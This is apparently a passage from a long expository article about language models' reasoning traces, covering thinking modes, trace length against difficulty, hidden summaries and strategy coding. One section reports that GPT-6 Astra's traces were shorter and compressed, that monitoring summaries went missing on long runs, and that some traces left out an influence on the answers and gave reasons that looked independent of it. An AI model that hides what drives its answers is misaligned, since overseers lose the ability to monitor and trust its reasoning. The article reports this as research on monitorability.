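When Δᵢ was large enough, the model earned extra reward for choosing to think. When direct answers were reliable and thinking did worse, it earned extra for answering directly. With these rewards alone, a choice to think would roughly indicate that thinking helps with the question. But Fang and colleagues also wanted to keep the model from using only one mode. If nearly all the answers in one training batch used thinking, thinking answers in the next batch lost part of their reward, whether or not their questions needed it. The finished model's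 choices therefore reflect both the benefit of thinking and a target for balance between the two modes.

To fix the document model that had stopped thinking, Wang and colleagues rewarded it for staying undecided between the two modes early in training and for choosing decisively later. They also compared the two modes' accuracy on each question. The reward pushed the model toward thinking when both modes did badly, and toward answering directly when both did about equally well. A model trained this way may think about a question even if thinking has never helped it there. Its choice to think is therefore fair evidence that the question is hard, but it doesn't show much about whether the thinking helped.

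We can see these distinctions only because the researchers published their reward formulas. Companies rarely publish theirs for commercial models, so when Claude or GPT produces reasoning for one question and not another, an outsider usually can't tell how much of the difference is due to the questions' difficulty and how much to training that rewards using fewer tokens.

### Reasoning with thinking switched off

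A model can still write a long answer when it skips the thinking block. Xu and colleagues restricted a 7B model to the non-thinking format, and it still wrote about 10,500 tokens per problem on AIME 2024. Ning and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B averaged 12,800 tokens on AIME 2025 with thinking off, more than half of the 23,100 it wrote with thinking on, so much of the working had evidently moved into the reply.

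Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, measured this leakage by comparing Qwen3-4B, a hybrid model, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older instruction-tuned model without a thinking mode. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Average lengths, in tokens, were:

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B, told not to think | Qwen3-4B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 703 | 1,583 | 4,384 |
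| AIME 2024 | 1,729 | 12,506 | 16,466 |
| GPQA | 775 | 2,679 | 11,371 |

They also counted reflective words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". The older model used none. When told not to think, the hybrid model used about one for every six replies on AIME 2024 and one for every 25 on MATH-500. With thinking on, it used 98 per reply on AIME 2024. The leak is therefore almost entirely extra length, and a search for hesitant phrases would miss most of it. The extra text probably helped, since the hybrid model scored 83 percent on MATH-500 without thinking and the older model scored 60 percent.

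Wang and colleagues attribute the leakage to the hybrid design, which uses the same parameters for both modes. The comparison in the table can't establish that, because the models also differ in size and generation. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is from the same family as the hybrid model but has no thinking mode, wrote 9,932 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 and used about two reflective words per reply, far more than the hybrid model did with thinking off. Newer models may have learned to write long solutions whether or not they have a thinking mode that can be switched off.

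Their own experiment is better evidence. They gave a model two copies of its feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, and used one copy each for thinking and non-thinking modes. They trained this divided version and an ordinary one from the same starting point on the same 54,000 examples. When both started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the ordinary version averaged six reflective words and 8,665 tokens per non-thinking reply on AIME 2024, with 35 percent accuracy. The divided version averaged 0.35 reflective words and 4,101 tokens, with 45 percent accuracy. Sharing parameters therefore seems to cause some of the leakage in that model. In the older Qwen2.5-7B, which had little to leak, the divided version's replies on AIME 2024 were somewhat longer than the ordinary version's.

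The amount of leakage also affects how much accuracy falls when thinking is turned off. Across Ning and colleagues' five benchmarks, Kimi-K2.5 wrote an average of 2,400 tokens with thinking off, and its score fell only from 73.9 to 72.3 percent. Seed-OSS-36B wrote an average of 915 tokens, and its score fell from 51.5 to 27.0 percent. Kimi is about thirty times as large, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to be careful with claims that a model does well "without thinking". A test of such claims has to prevent the model from writing any reasoning steps before the answer, as Lei and colleagues did by making models begin with the answer.

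### GPT-6 Astra's shorter traces

OpenAI ran tests of that kind before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported the results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report for the release. When the company prevented the model from reasoning in text, Astra could do far more than earlier models, including on tasks where it had to give a number immediately and couldn't move its working into the reply. OpenAI has no current plans to offer this setting to customers.

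The UK's AI Security Institute measured the change by estimating each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to solve the competition math problems that the model gets right half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's estimated horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. In an outside attempt at a similar measurement, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra did so well on ten of the shorter sets of tasks that the researchers had to invent ten sets of longer ones and assume it would fail them all. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that the horizon grew.

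Astra also writes less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it is free to write. With both models at medium effort, Astra's traces were much shorter, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. The same effort level evidently produces different amounts of written reasoning in different models. OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to have less "propensity and necessity" to put its reasoning into words, using Korbak and colleagues' terms for the reasons a model thinks out loud. Astra's short traces under ordinary conditions show a weaker propensity, and the answers it gave when it couldn't write steps show that it needs to write them for fewer tasks.

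OpenAI tested whether a second model could use Astra's shorter traces to answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The second model did worse with these traces than with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they lacked the evidence it needed. Most of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, but a gap persisted in a few tests. In one set of health questions, a change that the testers had introduced shifted Astra's answers. The traces left out this influence and gave reasons that looked independent of it, so writing more would not have helped.

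The trend toward less written reasoning is likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a later study of the company's own models, found that models do more without written steps as they get better at predicting text in their first stage of training. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. OpenAI also advertises, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that its newest models get better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens". A short trace from one of these models is weaker evidence that a question was easy than a trace of the same length from a 2024 model, because the newer model could have done more of the work without writing it down.

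### Raw traces, summaries and nothing

People who run an open-weight model such as Qwen3 on their own computers can read the whole trace, but users of commercial models usually can't. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic leaves the thinking text out of responses by default, though developers can ask for a summary. So if an app built on one of these models shows no reasoning, the model may have skipped thinking, or it may have thought at length while the app's developer left the display setting at its default.

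A summary is also a different text from the trace. Its number of steps and its tidy order may come from the summarizing, so counting its sentences or looking for signs of hesitation reveals little about what the model wrote. Sometimes there is no summary to read, even when the model has reasoned at length. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found this when they gave GPT-5.4 the facts of cases about freedom of expression from the European Court of Human Rights. The model had to write a legal assessment and predict whether the court had found a violation. In one setting it received only basic instructions. In another, an expert's step-by-step method told it how to analyze such cases, and in the third it first worked out a method from the court's official guide. OpenAI doesn't release the raw trace, but it bills for the tokens and may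 return a summary:

| | Hidden reasoning tokens per case | Tokens in the visible answer | Empty summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 1,709 | 1,341 | 50% |
| Expert's method | 2,016 | 963 | 20% |
| Method from the guide | 3,550 | 1,230 | 7% |

Half of the summaries were empty under the basic instructions, although the model had written more hidden text than visible text. Summaries were empty least often where the hidden reasoning was longest, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the expert's method added only about 300 tokens to the hidden reasoning while the share of empty summaries fell from 50 to 20 percent. The third setting also used a higher reasoning effort, so its figures don't show the effect of the prompt alone.

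Raina and colleagues graded the visible assessment rather than the summaries, because a summary is at most a condensed version and may be unfaithful. The model wrote the assessment on request, after the hidden trace, but it is easy to mistake for the model's reasoning because it goes through the facts and the law in order.

Long tasks can make the gaps worse. While testing Astra on simulated cyberattacks, the UK institute found that up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries it had intended to use for monitoring the model's reasoning were missing on long runs. When OpenAI gave it access to raw traces, the institute could generally follow them, although Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and used more unclear phrases. Customers without that access may learn nothing about a trace except the number of reasoning tokens on their bill.

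## What the number of steps says about difficulty and effort

Models tend to write longer reasoning traces for harder questions, but a trace of 8,000 tokens doesn't necessarily mean a harder question or more careful work than one of 800. A long trace is also poor evidence that the answer is right, and on some kinds of problem it is evidence that the answer is wrong.

### Tokens, sentences and numbered steps

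Researchers mostly count tokens, because a program can do it without deciding where one step ends and the next begins. But each family of models has its own tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, so the same text can have different lengths in different models. A tokenizer that cuts numbers into single digits turns 1048576 into seven tokens, while one that takes up to three digits at a time produces three. Recounting every trace with one tokenizer would make the lengths comparable but not the effort, because a larger model does more computation per token and may do more of the work without writing it down.

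Sentences and paragraphs are closer to what most readers mean by a step, but their number depends on writing style. A model that puts every equation on its own line will seem to take more steps than one that runs them together.

Whether successful attempts look shorter or longer than failed ones can depend on whether length is measured in steps or words. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) had six reasoning models write code for 100 programming tasks and number their reasoning steps. On the hard tasks, Alibaba's QwQ averaged 4.5 steps when its code worked and 6.2 when it didn't. But the steps were longer in the successful attempts, at about 42 words each compared with 30. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 191 words for a success and 184 for a failure, so the successful attempts were slightly longer in words despite having 27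 percent fewer steps.

The number of steps also depends on the procedure. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, trained small transformers to find the shortest route through a network. In this task they could define a step exactly, as one statement of a partial route and its length. Some models learned from traces that worked through the network layer by layer, in 33 steps on average. Others learned from traces that followed a route to its end and then backtracked, in 58 steps on average. Both procedures always found the shortest route, so a trace with 58 steps need not belong to a harder problem than one with 33. The longer traces also taught the models better, even when both groups trained on the same number of tokens. Padding the shorter traces with repeated steps didn't help, so length alone doesn't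 explain the difference.

The safest comparison of step counts is between traces that one model wrote under the same settings. Even then, any training that penalized length will have affected how much the model writes.

### Harder problems and longer attempts

Whether a model writes more on harder problems is a different question from whether its longer attempts at the same problem are better. The two are easy to confuse, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a model attempts an easy problem ten times and a hard problem ten times, with these results:

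| Invented numbers | Right attempts | Their average length | Wrong attempts | Their average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 8 | 300 tokens | 2 | 200 tokens |
| Hard problem | 2 | 1,200 tokens | 8 | 1,000 tokens |
| Both together | 10 | 480 tokens | 10 | 840 tokens |

On each problem, the right attempts are longer than the wrong ones, but in the bottom row the wrong attempts are longer because most of them were attempts at the hard problem, where all the traces are long. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that long reasoning causes mistakes and limit the model to 500 tokens, which would cut off every attempt at the hard problem.

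Studies often report only the equivalent of the bottom row. *How AI agents search*, for example, found that agents' correct answers usually came with shorter traces and fewer repeated searches, although the differences were small and some agents didn't show them. This finding compares questions the agents got right with other questions they got wrong. Easy questions need less searching and are more likely to be answered correctly, so differences in difficulty could produce the whole pattern even if more searching on any given question helped.

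### Trace length and human response time

Testing whether models write more on harder problems requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models, such as the time people need to solve them. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared human response times with the length of models' traces across seven kinds of reasoning (four in an early version of the study). According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, since a model's running time depends mostly on the hardware. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. ARC puzzles, in which pairs of colored grids illustrate a rule that the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid, took the most of both.

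The main figures come from Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), which compares the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces with human response times. Among problems of the same kind, the correlation averaged 0.57, which means that trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in how long people take over such problems. Across the averages for the seven kinds, the correlation was 0.97. This higher figure is less informative because it rests on only seven points, and even with a crude measure of work, sums would probably fall at one end and grid puzzles at the other.

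The relation also holds outside puzzles. *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation* (Davidson, 2025) found that trace length predicted people's decision times in a content moderation task for all three frontier models tested.

The length of a model's reasoning seems to reflect one kind of difficulty, the number of steps a problem requires. *Critical Thinking* (2025) used problems that amount to following a simple machine as it moves from one state to another. Models wrote more when the machine made more moves, but not when it had more possible states. A problem that is hard for some other reason, such as requiring an unusual idea, may not produce a long trace.

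A model can also get better at a task without writing more on the harder questions. Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026), in *m2sv*, gave models a map of an intersection and a street-level photo, and asked which way the camera was facing. They sorted 200 of these questions into thirds by how long people took to answer. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on the slower questions, but its accuracy fell from 82 percent in the easiest third to 50 percent in the hardest, while people's fell from 83 to 63 percent. The researchers also trained a small Qwen model on the task. Before training, its traces were long, and their length showed no consistent trend with difficulty. After training, its accuracy rose from 34 to 44 percent (guessing would score about 31), and its traces became short and nearly the same length on easy and hard questions.

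### When longer attempts fail

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist Separating Difficulty Registration from Deliberation Allocation*, used data released by de Varda and colleagues to examine how the length of an attempt relates to its success. The analysis covers six open-weight reasoning models and three kinds of problem. H-ARC contains 400 ARC-type visual puzzles, with records of 4,091 attempts by people. INTUIT tests physical and social intuition with short stories, and Cortes tests reasoning about relations.

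On the visual puzzles, models did write more where people took longer, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Models' failed attempts were also much longer than their successful ones. That comparison has the same problem as the bottom row of the invented table, and the models failed most of these puzzles (QwQ got 380 of 400 wrong). Wang therefore used a regression that gives every puzzle its own baseline:

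log tᵢ = α + βcᵢ + β_LRM(cᵢ × LRMᵢ) + δ_agent + γ_item + εᵢ

Here tᵢ is the length of attempt i, in seconds for people and tokens for models. cᵢ is 1 if the attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong, and LRMᵢ is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for a person. γ_item is a baseline for each puzzle, included because some puzzles take longer than others. δ_agent accounts for differences in overall log length between those making the attempts, α is a constant, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. β is the difference in log length between people's right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle. For models, the difference is β + β_LRM.

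With the invented numbers, including the baseline γ_item reverses the sign of β. If every attempt has the average length given in the table, a regression without γ_item gives β = −0.60, which means that right attempts are about 45 percent shorter than wrong ones. With γ_item, β is +0.29, which means that right attempts are about 34 percent longer.

Wang fitted people and models separately and also together. In the separate fits, a positive number means that right attempts were longer than wrong ones at the same problem. The last column gives β_LRM from the joint fit:

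| | People alone | Models alone | β_LRM, fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (H-ARC) | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning (INTUIT) | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning (Cortes) | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On the visual puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27 percent longer than their failures, while models' successful traces were about 24 percent shorter than their failed ones. The pattern is similar for intuitive reasoning, though the human difference there could be chance. Before Wang accounted for differences between the visual puzzles, people's right and wrong attempts hardly differed in length, because people solved the easy puzzles more often and more quickly.

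The Cortes relational reasoning problems are an exception. Fitted separately, both people and models were more successful when they took longer. When Wang fitted them together, the models' figure changed from +0.31 to −0.50. The joint fit uses one baseline per problem for both groups, and people supplied all but 348 of the 13,888 attempts, so the baseline mostly reflects how long the problem takes people. If a problem is hard only for models, they write long traces and fail, and the joint fit counts this as a link between length and failure. The separate fits avoid this distortion and are probably more reliable. They still support the contrast between people and models on the visual puzzles, but show no such contrast on Cortes. Each model also made only five to eight mistakes on Cortes, too few for a firm conclusion.

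A more basic limit is that the data contain only one attempt per model and problem, so the models' figures come from comparing different models on the same puzzle. If QwQ wrote a long trace and failed where DeepSeek-R1 wrote a shorter one and succeeded, the puzzle may have been harder for QwQ. The comparison can't show whether QwQ would have done better or worse if it had written less. Answering that would take many attempts by the same model at the same puzzle, like the ten in the invented example. Wang proposes going further by assigning token budgets at random and measuring how accuracy changes. The human figures have a similar weakness because the data don't identify participants. Patient people may succeed more often than impatient ones, regardless of how extra time would affect either group.

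Some people evidently worked hard and still failed, rather than giving up as the paper's title suggests. People solved the visual puzzles by editing a grid, and the fastest quarter of their failed attempts had a median of 16 edits, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Accounting for the number of edits cut the human difference from 0.24 to 0.13, so people spent part of the extra time in successful attempts making more edits.

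Wang also counted features of the text to see what failed traces contained. Longer traces tend to contain more of each feature, so these comparisons adjust for length as well as for puzzle and model. On the visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedging words, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters than correct ones. On relational reasoning, there was no clear difference in hedging, but the share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces, and their vocabulary was less varied. Phrases that retract an earlier statement, such as "scratch that", were not clearly linked to failure on either task.

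The simplest explanation is that failure makes traces long, because a model that hasn't found an answer keeps writing and sometimes repeats itself. DeepSeek-V3, a model without a separate thinking mode, also wrote more when it was wrong about relations, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on training to produce long traces. If this explanation is right, cutting traces short would save tokens but would not correct the wrong answers.

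### A maze solver that wrote too much

Models may write more on hard problems because they respond to the difficulty, or because similar problems had long solutions in their training data. Outsiders can't see a commercial model's training data, so they can't easily tell which explanation is right. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a transformer from scratch on a task where they knew exactly how much work each problem required.

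The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The training data came from A*, a standard search procedure that repeatedly explores the most promising cell. It scores each cell n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the moves left to the goal. A* keeps a record of each cell that it adds to its list and each cell that it explores, along with both numbers. The length of that record is proportional to the number of operations the search took, which gives an exact measure of difficulty. The researchers generated 500,000 mazes with one method, called Wilson's algorithm, and trained the model to write the A* record and then the path.

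The model solved 80 percent of new mazes of the same type, and its traces were visibly longer where the A* record was longer. The researchers then removed all the walls, leaving the model only an empty grid to cross. It produced a valid path for just 5 of 100 of these problems, and the length of its traces was almost unrelated to the length of the A* record. On some of the easiest problems, it wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit without finding a path. Trace length also stopped tracking difficulty on mazes generated by a method that produces very different layouts.

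Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a trace depends on how close a problem is to the training data, and that length matches difficulty on familiar mazes because of approximate recall. The claim about recall is less certain, because a model could have learned a real but limited version of A* that works on Wilson mazes and fails elsewhere. Either way, length matched difficulty well on familiar problems but not on unfamiliar ones.

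Large reasoning models are trained very differently from the maze model, which had about 380 million parameters, saw only one type of maze and learned purely by imitation, with no reward for finding a valid path. A large model has seen many versions of most simple tasks and has been rewarded for right answers, so we shouldn't expect it to use its whole token budget on easy questions. Large models do sometimes use more tokens on the easier of two tasks, though. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a study in which DeepSeek-R1 used far more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and square the result, although the second task includes the first.

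The lesson about unfamiliar problems carries over best. Correlations with human time were low on the visual puzzles, which are designed to be unlike anything a solver has seen. This fits the explanation from Palod and colleagues but supports it only weakly, because the puzzles differ from the other tasks in many ways and models failed most of the puzzles.

### The 2026 exchange over human-like effort

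*PNAS* published the comparison with human response times and later three letters criticizing it. De Varda and colleagues replied to each letter.

In one letter, as Hu and Wang summarize it, Dujmović used an analogy between a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues largely accepted this. They argued that the match is still a fact about how people and models distribute effort across problems, and that it needs explaining whether or not the two use the same procedure.

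Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answer six of the original sets of problems with different amounts of reasoning, from none to high effort. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. In a sample of 12 problems, the model also wrote about as much for sums of one-digit numbers as for sums of two-digit numbers, although people took longer over the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues argue that if the match reflected similar reasoning, more tokens should have raised the model's accuracy and fewer should have lowered it. They suggest that models write more on hard problems because the training data paired hard problems with longer solutions.

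The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, because it varied how much a model wrote on the same problem, while de Varda and colleagues compared different problems. A person also takes longer over harder sums, but wouldn't get many more of them right by spending twice as long on each. More reasoning could do little to improve accuracy on some of these sets, since Wang found that every reasoning model in the released data solved all the arithmetic problems. Still, removing the trace altogether lowered accuracy only slightly on five sets. Trace length seems able to track difficulty even on problems that the model could have answered without a trace.

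In reply, de Varda and colleagues looked at whether the model responds to the things that make arithmetic hard for people. Hu and Wang ran a larger version of this test with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on 168 problems, written either in digits or in words. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the version that is harder for people. The 48 are 16 comparisons repeated at three effort levels, and effort hardly changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic, so the total is less impressive than it sounds. The sums 21 + 54 and 27 + 58 are equally long, but only the second requires carrying. The larger model wrote reliably more when a sum in digits required carrying, so it wasn't just responding to the length of the question. People showed the same effect for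 sums in digits, but not clearly for sums in words.

Hu and Wang also tested whether the match with human times depends on the effort setting. It stayed almost the same at low, medium and high effort, and they conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens and that the setting acts only as an upper limit. This is plausible, but their experiment was a weak test of it. As they explain, a stable match means little if the setting doesn't change the length of the traces, and the setting barely changed the length on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on the other sets.

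They cite stronger evidence from distillation, in which a smaller model learns by copying a larger one's traces. In an earlier experiment by Hu and other colleagues, the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 in the original models to 0.34 in the distilled models, although the distilled models still wrote long traces. This counts against Vankov and colleagues' explanation that models match human times simply because they have copied longer solutions for harder problems. If that were right, the distilled models should have matched human times well, since they learned by copying. Reinforcement learning on right answers seems to produce a better match, perhaps because it rewards a model for writing enough to solve each problem.

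In the third letter, which was about faithfulness, Y. Hu argued that the tokens might help the model produce its next words without reflecting the computation behind them. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace can be useful without being a transparent record, just as what people say while solving a problem isn't a complete account of their thinking. The two sides are closer here than the exchange suggests, since De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain mistakes or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the real computation probably doesn't take place in language. The number of tokens can still be a reasonable guide to a problem's difficulty even if the words poorly describe how the model solved it.

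### Step counts in coding models

The coding experiment by Xue and colleagues shows how much the link between the number of steps and success can vary by model. All six models averaged between five and just over eight steps per task. The researchers considered raw traces too long for people to evaluate, so they prompted the models to organize their reasoning into numbered steps. The traces were therefore elicited, and the numbering reflects how each model responded to that request.

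On the 14 hardest tasks, the correlation between number of steps and success was +0.79 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which averaged 13.75 steps when it succeeded and 8.1 when it failed. The correlation was negative for DeepSeek-R1 (−0.58) and QwQ (−0.52), and weakly positive for OpenAI's o3-mini (+0.22). On the other 86 tasks, all the correlations were close to zero.

Xue and colleagues suggest that some models benefit from exploring at length while others do better when they are concise, but the models solved too few tasks to establish this. Gemini solved four of the 14 tasks and DeepSeek-R1 solved two, so one more solved task could have changed either correlation substantially. The correlations also compare different tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain them. For example, DeepSeek-R1 may have solved the two tasks that needed the fewest steps.

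The researchers also changed the number of steps directly, asking the models to retry failed tasks with 10 to 100 percent more steps. This sometimes worked, but success didn't rise steadily with the number of steps. On one task, going from six steps to nine led a model to handle an empty data file and a missing one, and its code then passed. But a second attempt will sometimes succeed without extra steps, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from adding them.

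When the models had to redo tasks they had already solved, but in fewer steps, some could still solve the ordinary ones with 10 to 40 percent fewer. On the hard tasks, most failed with only 10 percent fewer. One model went from seven steps to four and no longer mentioned reading the input file or saving the result, and its code failed. Cutting three repeated steps would have done less harm, but a step count doesn't distinguish repeated steps from necessary ones.

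## What the form of the steps says about strategy

Looking at what each step does can reveal things that a step count leaves out, such as whether a model tried one method or several. Researchers do this systematically by coding the trace. They divide it into steps, label the steps from a fixed list, and check how often two annotators agree. Some lists name a step's purpose, such as planning or checking, while others name the procedure that a stretch of text displays, such as reasoning from an assumption. The method comes from psychology, where researchers used it to study people who talked while solving problems, though they disagreed about what such talk can show.

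### Thinking aloud

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists distrusted what people said about their own thinking. They accepted such reports as a source of hypotheses, but not as confirmation. Nisbett and Wilson gave them a strong reason for this distrust in 1977, when they asked people in a variety of settings why they had behaved as they did. According to *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), people were no better than outside observers at identifying what in the situation had influenced them. Observers have no memory of another person's thinking, so if the people who acted did no better, their explanations probably came from general ideas about why people do things.

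Ericsson and Simon argued that findings like this one apply only to certain kinds of report. Someone who adds 27 and 58 aloud may say "carry the one" because the carried one is in short-term memory at that moment, and saying it takes little extra work. Someone who has to give a reason afterwards may never have had that reason in mind and may have to infer it. Ericsson and Simon therefore predicted that talking changes people's thinking only when the instructions call for information they wouldn't otherwise attend to. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), they again contrasted thinking aloud with describing or explaining one's thoughts.

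They treated even concurrent reports as data to be explained, like response times, rather than taking them at face value. Suppose a psychologist asks people whether they used subgoals to solve a problem. A "yes" is weak evidence, because people could easily say it without remembering any subgoal. If they immediately name particular subgoals that are relevant to the problem and fit the other evidence about how they solved it, their answer is much harder to explain unless they used those subgoals.

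This argument applies only partly to language models. It rests on a theory of human memory, in which people who think aloud say what is already in their short-term memory. A model's trace is itself the working memory, and its words don't necessarily describe what the network was computing. Models also learn from a lot of text that people wrote to communicate a finished solution, and Ericsson and Simon note that putting thoughts into words for someone else takes additional processing. ChatGPT-3.5's algebra about the bats reads more like a finished solution written for a reader than like someone thinking aloud.

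### Twelve problems about marbles

*Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) is the clearest attempt to identify a model's strategies from its steps. It uses 12 logic problems that Van der Henst, Yang and Johnson-Laird had given to people in 2002. Each problem has three or four statements about colored marbles in a box, and the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows, which it does in half of the problems. Five open-weight models each answered every problem five times, giving 300 responses.

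One problem has these premises:

1. The box holds a pink marble exactly when it holds an olive one.
2. If it holds an olive marble, it also holds a brown one.
3. It holds either a brown marble or a black one, but not both.

The proposed conclusion is that there is either a pink marble or a black marble, but not both. The largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, solved this problem in two different ways on two attempts. In condensed form:

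| Supposition following | Chain construction |
|---|---|
| Suppose there is a pink marble. | If pink, then olive. |
| Then there is an olive marble. | If olive, then brown. |
| So there is a brown marble. | If brown, then not black. |
| So there is no black marble. | So if pink, then not black. |
| The conclusion is true. | The conclusion is true. |

In supposition following, the solver assumes something about one marble and traces the consequences, producing a list of marbles that are present or absent. In chain construction, the solver builds a series of "if... then" statements, each starting where the previous one ended. In the compound strategy, the solver combines two or more statements into a new one and builds on the result. Here the solver would merge the first two premises into "if pink, then brown" and combine that with the third. In the symbolic strategy, the solver translates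 the problem into logical notation, such as P ↔ O for the first premise, or sets out a truth table.

Both of the model's answers are wrong. A box with only a brown marble satisfies all three premises but contains neither a pink marble nor a black one. Both responses cover the case where there is a pink marble but not the case where there isn't. They have different strategy labels despite making the same mistake, so the labels don't identify what went wrong. The two attempts also show that a strategy label describes only one response, since the same model may write something else the next time.

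Two students with experience in annotation read all 300 responses independently. They marked each passage that displayed a strategy and recorded whether the reasoning was sound and whether the final answer was correct. The usual measure of agreement between annotators is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters when one label is very common. Two annotators who each label 90 percent of steps "calculation" and the rest "other" would agree on 82 percent by chance, so if they agree on 91 percent, kappa is only 0.5.

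Mondorf and Plank's annotators reached an agreement of 0.98. The lowest value for any single label was 0.79, for a rare strategy in the smallest model. Agreement this high shows that trained readers can reliably recognize which strategy a response displays, but it doesn't show that the labels correspond to different processes in the network. In logic, deriving "not black" from the assumption "pink" amounts to proving "if pink, then not black", so the two columns of the table contain the same inferences in different grammar. In one response that the annotators coded as supposition following, the 70-billion-parameter model ended by restating its reasoning as a chain of conditionals. Whether the model starts with "suppose" or "if" may depend on little more than which word it happened to sample.

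### Preferred strategies and unsound reasoning

The table gives the percentage of each model's responses that displayed each strategy, had a correct final answer, and contained sound reasoning. One response can display several strategies.

| | Supposition | Chain | Compound | Symbolic | Correct | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 60 | 18 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35 | 10 | 35 | 8 | 55 | 25 |
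| Llama 2, 7B | 20 | 20 | 7 | 2 | 47 | 0 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 28 | 37 | 7 | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 45 | 50 | 3 | 7 | 57 | 32 |

The models clearly favored different strategies. Zephyr mostly followed suppositions, while Mistral drew compound conclusions as often as it followed suppositions. Zephyr is a further-trained version of a Mistral model, so later training can probably change which strategy a model favors considerably. The smallest Llama model showed no recognizable strategy in at least 48 percent of its responses, although it was told to show every step. A response can contain steps without showing a strategy, for example by restating each premise and then giving an answer.

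People's most common strategy, at 34 percent of those they used, was to draw a diagram of the possibilities, which no model did. Mondorf and Plank attribute this to people having pen and paper. If they are right, the form of the steps depends partly on what the solver can write with.

The last two columns show that the models often reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. At least a quarter of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's responses combined a correct answer with faulty reasoning, as did every correct response from the smallest model. In one response, the larger model concluded that there was no white marble because there was no red one, although the premises required exactly one of the two. Its final answer was still correct. Mistral did the opposite on one problem, reasoning soundly but giving the wrong answer.

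Guessing would get half of these true-or-false questions right, and all five models scored close to that, so many of their correct answers may have been lucky. Across all 300 responses, sound reasoning and correct answers were only moderately correlated (0.45).

Some newer evidence supports this. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) tested seven models on four benchmarks and used a classifier to check each reasoning trace for contradictions between consecutive sentences. The models' coherence scores had no statistically significant correlation with their accuracy. But this comparison uses 28 averages, one for each model on each benchmark, so it can't show whether a particular incoherent trace is more likely to end in a wrong answer.

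### What the request for steps may have changed

Mondorf and Plank elicited all their traces with a prompt. They told the model that it was taking part in an experiment on how people reason, and asked it to think aloud, report every step, and explain whether the conclusion followed. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step." It therefore combined two kinds of instruction that Ericsson and Simon distinguished, thinking aloud and explaining. They expected requests for an explanation to change people's thinking.

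Without those instructions, there would probably have been fewer traces to code. Lei and colleagues found visible reasoning in only about 5 percent of replies to yes/no questions when thinking was off, and a marble problem is in effect a yes/no question. The replies that still contained steps might not have been typical of the rest.

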